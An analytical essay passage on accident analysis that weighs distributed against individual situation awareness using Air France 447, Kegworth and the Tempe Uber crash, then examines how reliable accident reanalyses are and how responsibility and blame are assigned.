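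Alerting the operator is useful when there is time to respond and the operator can do something that the machine cannot. On the China Airlines flight, the captain had well over a minute to respond and could use the rudder, which the autopilot could not. By the time the software at Tempe registered an emergency, 1.2 seconds were left, and only the car could have braked soon enough to make a difference.

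Whether a machine should act also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, *H* the harm that acting would prevent and *C* the harm of acting unnecessarily. Acting is worthwhile on average if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. For the detector in the example above, *p* is about 1 per cent, so *H* has to be about 100 times *C*. Slowing gently for a possible pedestrian could easily meet this condition, but swerving into another lane might not. Slowing gently also gives the operator more time to look.

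With collision-avoidance commands, the system selects a climb or descent and the pilot flies it. If the other aircraft has the same equipment, the two systems coordinate their choices. This arrangement suits a danger that leaves the pilot enough time to move the controls but not enough to find the other aircraft and work out which way to go.

A machine that acts by itself should still report what it is doing. The China Airlines autopilot correctly turned the wheel, and this worked for a while. But the autopilot could turn the wheel only so far, and the captain needed to know about that limit before the autopilot reached it.

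## Do systems, and not people, lose awareness?

An investigator could say that the China Airlines captain, who did not notice the turned control wheel, had lost situation awareness. Salmon and colleagues object to explaining any accident that way. In their reanalysis of Air France 447 they argue that "it is the system itself that loses situation awareness". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

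1. Several agents together hold the awareness that a task needs, and no one of them holds all of it. (Conceptual)
2. Accidents involve failed exchanges among several agents. (Empirical)
3. When investigators blame one person's loss of awareness, the remedies that follow are aimed at that person, such as retraining or punishment. (Empirical)
4. Such remedies do little to prevent further accidents. (Empirical)
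5. Investigators should therefore ask why the system lost awareness, not who lost it. (Practical)

The conclusion also needs the unstated premise that the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, which air accident investigators already accept. But it hardly needs the conceptual premise. Someone who thinks awareness exists only in people's heads could accept the three empirical premises and agree that investigators should study failed exchanges.

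### Whether a display can be aware

Endsley defended the individual model in 2015 by listing seven fallacies in the literature on situation awareness. Endsley argued that displays and computers are sources of awareness but only a decision maker can have it, and that information a pilot has not noticed is not awareness. On this view, an artefact could have awareness only if it were a cognizant, independent decision maker. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, agreed with the list and strongly endorsed the concept of situation awareness.

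Much of this dispute is about terminology. Endsley would call the vibration gauge at Kegworth a source of awareness that neither pilot used, while Salmon and colleagues would call it an agent whose information did not reach the pilots. The facts and the obvious remedy, a warning light, are the same under either description.

Endsley's more serious objection was that if awareness belongs to the system, the necessary information only has to be somewhere in the system. The Kegworth aircraft would then have had excellent awareness right up to the crash, since a gauge displayed the crucial fact and dozens of passengers knew it. Salmon and colleagues answer this objection by requiring the right information to reach the right agent at the right time. But if the information has to reach the commander, individual awareness still matters, because the requirement is met only if the commander knows it.

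Endsley's exception for independent decision makers has become less hypothetical since 2015. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) applies the three levels to AI agents: what they detect, how they represent the task and their human colleagues' aims, and what they expect to happen next. A pitot tube meets neither of Endsley's two requirements, independence and cognizance. An AI agent that plans its own work meets the first, but whether it meets the second is a much harder question.

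### Dekker's objection about hindsight

Dekker has a different objection to the idea of lost awareness. He argues that saying a pilot lost awareness means only that we now know more about the situation than the pilot did then. Investigators know how the flight ended, so they can pick out the few facts that would have saved it and point out that the pilot did not have them.

Dekker also repeats a charge of circularity that the psychologist John Flach made in the 1990s: the crew lost awareness because they were complacent, and we know they were complacent because they lost awareness. Dekker accuses the NTSB of reasoning this way about a crew that took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 and crashed, killing 49 people.

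Salmon and colleagues accept nearly all of this as a criticism of the individual model, but say that their own theory escapes it. They explain a system's loss of awareness by saying that awareness is "an emergent property of sociotechnical systems", meaning that it arises from the interaction of people and equipment. The reason they give for calling it emergent is that nobody can reduce it to individual cognition.

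This is not a good answer to why awareness failed on a particular day. It only describes what sort of property awareness is, and that description would be just as true of a flight that landed safely.

Proponents of distributed awareness could have given a better defence against the charge of circularity. An explanation is circular when the only evidence for it is the event it is supposed to explain. For Air France 447, the flight recorder shows the false speeds and the nose-up inputs, and anyone can inspect the cockpit and see that one pilot's stick does not move the other's, so none of this has to be inferred from the crash. But someone who blames an individual can use the same defence. At Tempe, a camera recorded the operator looking down, so her inattention is not inferred from the collision either.

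The hindsight objection is harder to escape. Dekker imagines a lawyer asking a doctor whether they knew that the drug combination that killed a patient had caused the same patient problems 18 years earlier, in another state. The doctor did not know. Salmon and colleagues rewrite the scene so that the doctor can reply that the information was somewhere in the system but never arrived. That may help the doctor in court, but it does not remove the hindsight, because the lawyer and the doctor are still discussing the one entry in 18 years of medical records that turned out to matter. Analysts who list missing concepts choose them in much the same way.

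Salmon and colleagues also say that they avoid having to infer what people are thinking, because they study exchanges instead. This is only partly true, since they had to judge how the pilots understood the Air France stall warning to code it as "misunderstood".

### Whether blaming a person leads only to fixing the person

Salmon and colleagues write that a focus on individual cognition "inevitably leads to" remedies that try to fix the operator. Some accidents fit this pattern. In 2008, an XL Airways Germany A320 crashed after its crew improvised a demonstration of its stall protection, which could not work because the angle-of-attack sensors had jammed. The BEA's summary gives one recommendation, for changes to pilots' training exercises and procedures. Its summary of a 2009 Colgan Air crash, in which the captain responded wrongly to a stall warning, also gives one recommendation, again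 for training. Investigators may have made other recommendations that the summaries leave out.

"Inevitably" is too strong, because the official report on Kegworth blamed the pilots' haste but also recommended a new alert, better testing of displays and external cameras.

Salmon and colleagues' main example, the level crossing at Kerang, is also evidence against their argument. The investigators cited only the truck driver's response, yet the crossing then got boom gates, LED lights, rumble strips and active warning signs on the approach. Salmon and colleagues dismiss these changes as a "component fix", an attempt to correct the driver with more warnings.

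But they also list what was wrong with the system at Kerang. People had not passed on reports of earlier near misses. Physical features hid the approaching train. A risk assessment had rated the crossing too low to get full boom barriers any time soon. If the lack of barriers was a failure of the system, it is odd to call installing them a remedy aimed at the driver. Barriers help everyone who uses the crossing, including someone like this driver, who had used it weekly for seven years without meeting a train.

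Endsley's model also allows an analyst to look beyond the person. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care*, a study of 200 reported incidents, sets out Endsley's classification of errors. The first two entries are "Data was not available" and data that was hard to detect. The frozen pitot tubes fit the first and the Kegworth gauge fits the second. However, the classification does not prompt an analyst to ask who or what else had the missing data. A distributed analysis does, and at Kegworth dozens of people in the cabin had it.

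The claim that remedies aimed at people work poorly has less support than one might expect. Salmon and colleagues point out that some kinds of accident keep happening despite well-intentioned countermeasures. The countermeasures may have failed, or there may have been even more accidents without them. We can't tell which without accident rates from before and after they were introduced. If recurrence is evidence against training, it is also evidence against gates and warning lights.

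The evidence is better for a narrower claim, that training pilots in a procedure does not ensure they will use it. All three Air France pilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator, but none of them started the procedure, which was not unusual.

### Thirteen crews that kept control

The BEA studied 13 other flights on which Airbus A330s or A340s lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. Five airlines supplied the data. All 13 aircraft stayed within their flight envelopes.

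| | The 13 other flights | Air France 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot disconnected by itself | 13 | Yes |
| Crew followed the unreliable airspeed procedure | None, as far as the data and the crews' accounts show | No |
| Stall warning sounded | 9 | Yes |
| Longest unbroken loss of valid speed readings | 3 minutes 20 seconds | About a minute, before the stall |
| Changes in altitude | About 1,000 feet, apart from deliberate descents of up to 3,500 feet | A climb of about 3,000 feet, then a fall into the sea |

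These 13 flights are the most serious difficulty for the argument that the system lost awareness. Their pitot tubes also supplied false speeds to the computers, and their flight directors also disappeared and came back. At least one crew had false readings for much longer than the Air France pilots did. The failed exchange between the sensors and the computers therefore can't explain why the Air France aircraft crashed and the others did not.

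Salmon and colleagues could reply that awareness was poor on those flights as well. Four of the 13 crews did not identify the problem. Two of them thought the angle-of-attack readings disagreed, and the other two thought the speeds were wrong without recognising them as unreliable. None of the 13 crews seems to have used the procedure written for this situation. So the Air France pilots' confusion was fairly ordinary, and its likely causes are things all these crews shared, such as training and displays. In support of this, the BEA notes that the speed anomaly was far less noticeable than the autopilot disconnection, and it calls the pilots' surprise "a normal reaction for any crew".

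The objection and the reply are answers to different questions. What crews share can explain why they so often fail to recognise unreliable airspeed, but not why Air France 447 in particular crashed. The main difference on that flight was how the pilots flew. The pilots on the other flights kept the nose at its cruising attitude or descended, and five crews descended deliberately after a stall warning. On Air France 447, the pilot flying raised the nose, then raised it again after the stall warning began to sound continuously.

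This is also a problem for the individual model. Some of the crews that kept control did not know what was wrong, so a lack of awareness, whether the crew's or the system's, does not by itself distinguish the flight that crashed from those that did not. Wickens's distinction between awareness and the decisions and actions that follow it is useful here, because a pilot does not need to know why the autopilot has disconnected to leave the nose where it is.

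An A330 belonging to the Brazilian airline TAM came closer to disaster in November 2003, when ice blocked at least two of its pitot tubes. Both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them all the way, and the nose rose to 13 degrees. This set off the stall warning several times, and they responded by pushing the nose down hard. The flight was rough for four minutes, with forces that at times would have lifted anyone without a seat belt off their seat, but the altitude varied by less than 600 feet. These pilots made the same initial mistake as the pilot flying on Air France 447, in the same type of aircraft, but then reacted to a warning that the Air France pilots never mentioned.

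Thirteen flights is a small sample. Even if one in five such events ended in a crash, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing 13 safe outcomes in a row (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). The sample was also not random, because the BEA left out several known events for lack of information. The comparison shows that crews could recover and often did, but not how likely an average crew was to recover.

### A claim that fits every accident

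Salmon and colleagues write that failed transactions "lie at the root of" accidents in complex systems such as aviation. They also report that Griffin and colleagues, who studied Kegworth, drew the same conclusion about all adverse aviation events. Evidence against such a claim is hard to imagine.

An analyst can find a failed exchange behind any accident, because the category of absent transactions covers even exchanges nobody had planned for. If a rotten tree falls on a parked car, the analyst can count it as an absent transaction that nobody told the car's owner the tree was rotten, and as another that no sensor in the tree warned the council.

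The individual model has the same weakness. After any accident, there is something that somebody did not know, which is Dekker's point about hindsight.

One reply is that the four kinds of transaction failure are a checklist for finding problems, not a hypothesis about accidents, and that a checklist can be useful without being falsifiable. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but anyone who makes it has to give up the claim about the root cause of accidents.

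Another reply is to make the claim testable. When Stanton and colleagues proposed the theory in 2006, they wanted measures that could help predict performance. One test would be to give analysts records of the first few minutes of many emergencies, without telling them which ones ended badly, and ask them to count the failed exchanges. If the theory is right, the count should help predict the outcome. This would probably be a demanding test, because several of the exchanges that failed on Air France 447 must have failed on the 13 flights too.

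Particular exchanges of information are easier to test than the general claim that systems, not people, lose awareness. Researchers could give crews the Air France emergency in a simulator and vary whether the sidesticks move together and whether the pilots have recently practised recovering from stalls. If linked sticks helped only the unpractised crews, that would suggest that a better exchange of information can make up for a lack of skill.

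The awareness of individual people and that of the whole system probably both matter. The pilot flying on Air France 447 heard and answered a correct instruction to go down, but the aircraft kept climbing, so better communication might not have been enough without better flying. On the TAM flight, the pilots' response to the stall warning made up for a failure in the equipment.

Stanton and Salmon took a more moderate position in a 2017 review with other researchers. They concluded that no single approach to situation awareness suits every problem, and that researchers should choose among individual, team and system models to fit the problem. This is hard to reconcile with the view that individuals do not lose awareness, because there would then be nothing to study with an individual model.

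### A strong thesis and a weak one

Salmon and colleagues make two different claims, often within a page of each other. The stronger claim is that only systems lose awareness, and the weaker is that one person's loss of awareness is never enough to explain an accident.

In their Air France paper, Salmon and colleagues make both claims. They write that systems lose awareness, "not the individuals working within them", but also that the system lost awareness "rather than the aircrew alone", which implies that the aircrew lost it too. In their reply to Dekker, they deny that an individual's loss of awareness can be the cause of an accident, "Not because loss of situation awareness doesn't happen", but because saying so is not useful. They therefore concede that the strong thesis is false, at least if the words have their usual meaning.

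The accidents count against the strong thesis as well. Any adequate account of Kegworth has to include the fact that some people in the cabin knew something the pilots did not. Salmon and colleagues rely on such differences themselves when they list a concept as missing even though another agent had it.

Proponents could save the strong thesis by using "awareness" only for systems and "knowledge" for what individual people have. But then the thesis would be true by definition, and no accident could be evidence for it.

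The weak thesis fits the five cases much better. The Air France emergency began with a failure between machines. The large screens on the Vincennes could not show altitude, and the car at Williston let its driver take his hands off the wheel for minutes at a time. Tempe is the hardest of the five for it to explain, because the operator was breaking a clear rule, but even there the car gave her no useful alert.

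In all five accidents, an explanation that stopped at one person's loss of awareness would leave out something important that a designer or manager could have changed. But five accidents can't show that such an explanation is never enough. If a cyclist reading a text message rides into a parked car on an empty street, the cyclist's loss of awareness may explain nearly everything. The weak thesis is safer as advice to investigators of complex systems than as a law about all accidents.

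A failure of the system is not always a sufficient explanation either. Salmon and colleagues advise investigators to start with the system and work inwards to the individual "if necessary", and for Air France 447 it is necessary. The frozen tubes and confusing displays explain how the pilots got into difficulty, but 13 other crews got into similar difficulty and kept control. To explain why this crew lost control, an investigator has to look at what these pilots did and what they failed to tell each other.

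## How far reconstructions from accident reports can be trusted

The reanalysis of Air France 447 rests on three analysts' reading of one official report and a translated voice recording. The method is unreliable if other analysts would produce a different account from the same material. Even if they would all produce the same account, it could be false, for example because of an error in the source material, in which case the method is reliable but not valid.

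### What 91 per cent agreement means

Salmon and colleagues compared the networks that one analyst had drawn alone with those from the other two analysts. The two sets agreed on 91 per cent of the concepts in use and 75 per cent of the missing ones. They did not measure agreement on the links between concepts, which they attribute to the constraints of the project, but they say they met little disagreement when they settled the final networks. They also give no agreement figure for sorting the 15 failed exchanges into four kinds, although their argument depends heavily on that step.

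All three analysts had long experience with the theory, so the figures measure agreement among people with similar training. An investigator new to the method might agree less with these analysts.

Simple percentages also flatter coders, because people who guess will sometimes agree. *Achieving Reliability*, a textbook chapter on coding written material, therefore has readers calculate a corrected figure as well. Suppose two people sort 100 statements, and each marks 90 of them "relevant" at random. They will agree on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). A common correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how much of the remaining distance the coders covered:

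κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If these two people agreed on 91 statements, κ would be (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between chance agreement and perfect agreement.

κ is hard to calculate for missing concepts because it depends on how many concepts both analysts considered and left out, and they did not start from a list. Suppose each analyst names 14 missing concepts and 12 are the same. They then agree on 75 per cent of the 16 concepts named between them. The same lists would give a κ of about 0.52 if there were 20 possible concepts and about 0.83 if there were 100.

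When two people writing free lists both include "reconfiguration to alternate law", they do so because they read it in the same official report. They would seldom both include it by chance, so chance agreement is probably not the main worry.

### Dependence on the official report

When two analysts both copy the investigators' list of things of which a pilot was "not necessarily aware", their agreement shows that the investigators' wording was clear, but it does not show that the pilot lacked the information.

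The analysts listed the freezing of the pitot tubes as a missing concept because nothing in the official report suggested that the pilots knew about it. But pilots in an emergency do not say everything they think, and a voice recorder captures only what they say. The pilots may have known about some of the missing concepts and not mentioned them.

Even a translator's choice of words can affect a reconstruction. Oliver and colleagues quote the pilot flying as saying near the end that he had been at "maxi nose-up for a while". Salmon and colleagues quote the same remark as saying that he had "had the stick back the whole time". The second version sounds as if he is admitting that he pulled back throughout the emergency, which would be wrong, because he had pushed the stick forward several times.

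Salmon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody involved in the flight or the investigation checked their networks, which they say are probably snapshots rather than full descriptions. The pilots were dead, but the investigators could have said whether the analysts had understood their report. Operators who survive an accident can explain what they expected, but their memories need checking against recordings. The operator at Tempe said she had been using the tablet, but its data showed she had not. Several of the Vincennes crew remembered altitudes that their displays had never shown before the missiles hit.

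### The Tempe reanalysis against the final findings

The Tempe crash is a rare case where a reanalysis can be checked against better evidence. Stanton and colleagues compared their eight methods before the NTSB had finished its investigation. They worked from the NTSB's four-page *Preliminary Report* of May 2018 and news websites. The final findings followed in November 2019.

| Subject | Preliminary Report | Stanton and colleagues | NTSB's final findings |
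|---|---|---|---|
| Street lighting | Present, but not shining directly on the place where Herzberg crossed | "no roadway lighting" | Six lamps within about 600 feet, five of them working when police arrived, and enough light to see her |
| Volvo's automatic braking | Off while Uber's system was driving | Uber's software called for it, but Uber's engineers had disabled it | A separate system, off while Uber's system was driving |
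| Uber's own emergency braking | Not enabled, to avoid erratic behaviour | Not distinguished from Volvo's | Available up to a limit, after a one-second pause, if it could prevent the collision |
| Alert to the operator | None, by design | None | One, 0.2 seconds before impact |

The preliminary report already stated that there was some lighting, so the early date does not excuse the mistake about it. Stanton and colleagues may have read too much into the remark that the lighting did not shine directly on the crossing point. Video from the car may also have misled people. The NTSB later warned that visibility at the site was considerably better than one of the car's recordings suggested.

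The mistake affected the analysis by Stanton and colleagues, who suggested that Herzberg might have missed the signs because the road had no lighting. They listed the unlit street as a threat in one of their diagrams and recommended better lighting. The final findings give little support to that recommendation, although the signs may still have been hard to read at night.

The mistake about braking came more from the early sources. The preliminary report described the Volvo's braking system and Uber's separately but covered Uber's only briefly, so journalists could easily confuse the two. Fortune (2018), for example, reported that the car had detected Herzberg but that its "automatic braking system was disabled". Stanton and colleagues wrote that the car had activated its automatic emergency braking, which did not respond because Uber's engineers had disabled it. In fact, Uber's software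 followed its own braking rules and did not try to activate the Volvo's system.

Stanton and colleagues merged the two systems in their analysis and so missed one of the most important failures in the crash. Uber's software registered an emergency but, for a full second, neither braked nor alerted the operator. Their advice to leave the Volvo's safety equipment switched on was sound, and the NTSB also criticised Uber for disabling it. But none of their 21 recommendations required engineers to remove the one-second pause.

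At least four of the eight analyses, including the AcciMap and the EAST networks, describe the software as calling on brakes that Uber had disabled. All eight used the same sources, so this agreement is weaker confirmation than it may seem.

The broader conclusions held up better. Like the NTSB, Stanton and colleagues found failures in Uber's management and in government oversight as well as in the car. They were also comparing methods, and a few wrong details matter less for that purpose. Still, the comparison suggests that a reanalysis can correctly identify which organisations need attention but be wrong about what happened in the last two seconds, which claims about failed exchanges often concern.

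Official findings can change too. The software first classified Herzberg as an unknown object according to the preliminary report, but as a vehicle according to the final one. The final findings also depend on data from Uber, although the NTSB checked the car's movements against Volvo's separate recordings. Official findings are a better standard than news stories, but they can still be wrong.

### Hindsight and missing concepts

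Hindsight bias can enter a reanalysis twice. Official investigators already know about the crash when they choose which facts to report. The analyst, who also knows about it, then uses those facts to decide which concepts were missing.

A single list also makes every missing concept look equally important. The Air France list includes both the stall and the alert to air traffic control, though the alert could hardly have helped the pilots.

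Salmon and colleagues suggest that agreement on missing concepts was lower because they had not tried to list such concepts before, and that a clearer definition would help. It probably would, and analysts might agree almost perfectly if they counted "anything the official report says the crew did not know". But their agreement would not establish that the crew lacked the information, or that having it would have changed anything.

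One partial remedy is to apply the same coding to flights that ended safely. If analysts drew networks for the 13 other Airbus flights that lost their speed readings, they could see which concepts were missing there too.

### Analysts with a theory to support

Salmon and colleagues say that one aim of their study was to test whether analysts can usefully treat loss of awareness as a property of a system. The study was a weak test because analysts who look for failed exchanges can find them in any accident. A fairer test would give the same accident report to analysts who prefer Endsley's model and compare both groups' results with evidence that neither had used.

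Professional investigators have preferences among accident models. For *Systemic accident analysis*, Underwood and Waterson (2013) interviewed 42 safety experts in ten countries, including nine full-time accident investigators. Six of the nine said that experience and training affected how people analyse accidents. One investigator liked the "Swiss cheese" model because it felt like a natural way to investigate. In that model, an accident happens when holes in several layers of defence line up. A researcher said that training with other people would probably have led to a different default model.

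Employers and clients also influence the work. Nearly half of the experts said the need to hold someone accountable affected the analysis. One described a system set up mainly to help with legal proceedings. Another had clients who wanted their own tools applied in ways that kept "black spots" off their safety records. Some investigators had to enter their findings in databases built around simple chains of cause and effect, which could obscure evidence about the wider system.

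These interviews show that experts think their models matter, but they don't show how much the models change their findings. The experts were also a convenience sample, so the proportions may not hold for the profession. Some agencies try to limit personal bias by having an investigator present the evidence to colleagues, who challenge it. That should catch weak inferences, although colleagues with the same training may overlook the same things.

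Researchers can also disagree about what counts as validation. In *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (2013), Underwood and Waterson applied three methods to the official report on a fatal train derailment at Grayrigg, in north-west England. They called one of these, a version of the Swiss cheese model, empirically validated because Australia's transport investigators had used it since 2002. Long use shows that investigators find a model practical, but it does not show that the causes they identify with it are the real ones.

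All three methods gave a systems view of the derailment, which is some evidence against the idea that only the newer methods can. But the official investigators had already examined track workers, managers and regulators, so every method had plenty of material. With only a short police report on the same derailment, the methods might have differed more clearly, or all of them might have failed to give a systems view.

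### What the supporting studies tested

The study of 20 helicopter pilots offers some of the best support for the perceptual cycle. Researchers were able to sort the pilots' accounts into schema, action and world, which suggests that these categories suit the way pilots talk about their decisions. The study does not show that an analyst can work out a pilot's expectations from an official report. Researchers could test this by asking analysts to infer a surviving pilot's schema from the written record alone, then comparing their answers with an interview of that pilot.

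The agreement percentages for Plant's analysis of Kegworth, 80 to 86, are more relevant to the reanalyses because the coders worked from an official report. But they coded segments that Plant had already chosen. Their agreement about whether a segment describes an action or a belief does not show that anyone held the belief, or that Plant chose the right segments.

AcciMap has had more formal tests. *Developing a contributing factor classification scheme for Rasmussen's AcciMap* (Goode, Salmon and colleagues, 2017) evaluated a set of categories meant to make the method more consistent. The researchers measured whether coders agreed with themselves and one another, and how often their answers matched a reference set. In two rounds of coding, the matches averaged 73.9 and 75.3 per cent for broad categories, which was acceptable. For detailed categories they averaged 67.6 and 70.8 per cent,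 which was not consistently acceptable. The researchers concluded that the scheme did not yet meet the requirements for reliability or validity. They deserve credit for publishing this, since Salmon is a leading advocate of these methods.

Their measure of validity is limited, though. Matching a reference set shows that coders can apply the categories as intended, but if the reference answers misdescribe an accident, a coder who matches them perfectly will misdescribe it too.

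Hulme, Stanton and colleagues compared three methods, AcciMap, STAMP-CAST and AcciNet, in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*. They found no meaningful overall difference in how consistently analysts repeated their own work, so investigators have little reason to prefer one of the three for its consistency. This result doesn't show whether the analyses were correct, because analysts can consistently repeat their own mistakes.

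Researchers have tested HFACS, which sorts failures into fixed categories, more often. *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, by Cohen and the system's creators, Wiegmann and Shappell, reviews 14 papers published between 2001 and 2014, most of which reported acceptable reliability. However, *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* reports low agreement on categories among both controllers and human factors specialists in a military air traffic control test.

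The task in many of these studies is easier than reconstructing an accident. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, recruited 125 safety professionals from two-day training workshops and had them classify 95 causal factors, five for each of 19 categories. The participants were given the factors, whereas someone drawing an awareness network has to find them in a long text, decide which matter and work out how they are connected. HFACS results, whether good or poor, are therefore weak evidence of how far awareness networks can be trusted.

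### Language models as coders

A language model could apply one definition of a missing concept to thousands of reports, including reports on minor incidents that no research team has time to code. This would make it much easier to compare accidents with flights that ended safely. But the results would still depend on what investigators wrote. A model that read only the early news stories about Tempe could treat the two braking systems as one, just as people did.

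High agreement between two runs of the same model would also be weak evidence of accuracy, because both runs would share the same training and so probably the same errors. Hindsight would be hard to remove, because even if researchers delete the crash from a report, a model trained on accounts of Air France 447 may recognise the flight from the report's first paragraph. Obscure or invented incidents would make a better test, particularly if researchers already knew what each person involved had seen and understood.

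### A study with a known answer

Researchers could get that knowledge from a flight simulator. They would put airline crews through several emergencies, record their speech, control inputs and eye movements, and then interview each pilot separately while replaying the flight. Writers with no stake in the theory would turn the recordings into reports in the style of official accident investigations, without seeing the interviews.

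Each report would have two versions, identical except that the aircraft lands in one and crashes in the other. Each analyst would see only one version. Some analysts would have trained in distributed awareness, some in Endsley's model and some in neither. All would work from the same list of perhaps 60 concepts and mark which ones each pilot and display held at a given moment. With a fixed list, researchers could correct the analysts' agreement for chance.

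The interviews and eye movements would show how often the pilot had noticed a concept that analysts marked as missing. If analysts who read about a crash marked more concepts as missing than those who read about a landing, the difference would directly measure the effect of hindsight. Differences between the three groups would show how much an analyst's theory affects the result. The writers could also produce a version that emphasised the pilots' mistakes, to see how much the wording alone changed the findings.

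The study would have limits, because an eye tracker records where a pilot looked, not what the pilot understood, and pilots in a simulator know that they will survive. But it could have a second stage. Each group of analysts would recommend one change to the cockpit or the training, and new crews would fly the same emergencies with that change. If the crews using one group's change recovered more often, that group's method would have proved useful, even if nobody could be sure what the first crews had been thinking.

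## Who is held responsible when the failure lies in the system

Investigators can explain an accident without deciding who deserves blame. Employers, prosecutors and courts have to decide whether somebody should lose a job, go to prison or pay damages, and a finding that the system failed does not help them much. They also need to define "responsible", because the word has several meanings.

### Four kinds of responsibility

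A person or object that contributed to an accident is causally responsible for it. Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a job or position, such as a lifeguard's duty to watch the pool. Moral responsibility means deserving blame, which normally requires that the person could have known better and acted differently. Legal responsibility is whatever the law imposes, such as a criminal conviction or an order to pay damages.

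Someone can be responsible in one sense but not in another. If a lifeguard has a heart attack and a swimmer drowns, the lifeguard had a duty and did not carry it out, but does not deserve blame. An employer may have to pay for an employee's carelessness even if the employer was not careless.

The table applies the four kinds to the crash at Tempe. The moral entries are judgements, and other people could weigh the same facts differently.

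| | Causal | Role | Moral | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Did not brake until after the impact | To watch the road and take over | Considerable, because a television show was streaming on her phone, though Uber had given her a task that people do badly | Pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| Uber | Added the one-second pause, provided no timely alert and removed the second operator | To design and supervise its tests safely | Considerable, because it had already caught other operators using phones | No criminal charge; settled with Herzberg's family |
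| Elaine Herzberg | Crossed in front of the car | To take ordinary care | Slight | None |
| The car | Lost track of Herzberg's path | None | None | None |

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the charging decision to another Arizona county, whose attorney, Polk (2019), explained the transfer in a letter. Fortune (2019) reported that Polk found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019) adds that Polk wanted the police to investigate the operator further.

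Prosecutors later charged the operator with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. He argued that a crash was "not a question of if but when" once Uber had put her in the car without a colleague. The prosecutor said that she had "one job and one job only". According to the county attorney's statement in MLex's *Driver in Uber autonomous vehicle pleads guilty in Arizona crash* (2023), the plea agreement makes the offence a misdemeanour only if she completes the sentence.

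The law of negligence helps to explain why Uber paid while the operator got a criminal record. In *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?*, written with McDermid and Porter, the lawyer Phillip Morgan points out that a crime requires more serious fault than a claim for damages. Convicting a company is especially hard. In the UK, for example, corporate manslaughter requires fault by senior management. Winning damages from Uber would have been easier, because an employer usually has to pay for an employee's negligence at work.

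### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator similarly absorbs the blame and protects the technology. Elish thinks this can happen by accident or by intention.

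Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the pumps that would have cooled the core. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission found deeper causes, including the design of the control room, but even the commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

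An operator is a moral crumple zone only if they are blamed for an accident they had little power to prevent. At Tempe, all the criminal blame fell on the operator, but whether she had so little power is debatable. McDermid and Porter cite experts who believe that people can concentrate on monitoring for 10 to 30 minutes at most. They also describe a Volvo experiment in which drivers were told that an automated car would not respond to emergencies and that they would have to brake. A third braked promptly, a third waited to see what the car would do, and a third never braked. McDermid and Porter appeal to the principle that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do.

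This is a good defence of an operator who tries to watch the road and drifts off, but a weaker one of an operator who sets out with a television show playing, because someone who cannot stay alert for an hour can still put a phone away. In 2023, the operator's lawyers said that she had instead been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If so, Uber's own communications were part of the distraction. She pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide which account was true.

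The Kegworth pilots fit Elish's idea better, although their employer, not a court, penalised them. Both were badly injured in the crash. British Midland dismissed them after the official report criticised their actions, and later settled the first officer's claim of unfair dismissal. They had full control of the throttles, so they lacked information more than control. The same was true of the operators at Three Mile Island.

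Blame does not always fall on the nearest human, as the Vincennes case shows. Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci decided that nobody should be disciplined, rejecting a proposal to censure one officer in the air-defence team, and the Navy later awarded Captain Rogers the Legion of Merit for his time in command. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without accepting legal liability. Some relatives had also sued companies that built Aegis, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because the ship had been in combat, so no jury considered whether the displays were badly designed. An organisation that believes its people acted properly in combat may protect both them and its equipment from blame.

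### Air France 447: acquittal, then conviction

Elish's other main example is Air France 447, where early blame centred on the pilots. On 21 May 2026, the Paris appeal court convicted Air France and the aircraft's manufacturer, Airbus, of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

The case had nearly ended twice. Investigating judges dropped it in 2019, and a lower court acquitted both companies in April 2023. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the lower court had found some "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash. The appeal court disagreed about that link. The Cour d’appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026) lists four faults by Airbus and two by Air France, and describes each as an indirect but certain contribution to the deaths:

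- Airbus had not designed the ECAM to display a message explaining the failure in its first seconds.
- Airbus had not introduced its stall recovery procedure before the crash. Experts told the court that the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet.
- Airbus kept the sensor fault in the category "major" when it should have been "hazardous". This stood in the way of an order from the European regulator to correct the problem, and of grounding the aircraft.
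- Airbus was slow to tell airlines what it knew about ice in the pitot tubes.
- Air France had not trained its crews adequately for the situation.
- Air France had not made proper use of its own crews' reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009.

Several of these are failed exchanges of information. Salmon and colleagues had coded the missing ECAM explanation as an absent transaction a decade earlier.

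The court's finding that an explanatory ECAM message would have allowed the crew to react correctly is open to doubt. The co-pilots soon realised that they had lost their speed readings, but still did not start the right procedure. A message might have prompted them to start it, or they might have overlooked it among the other messages. The faults in training are easier to connect to what the pilots did.

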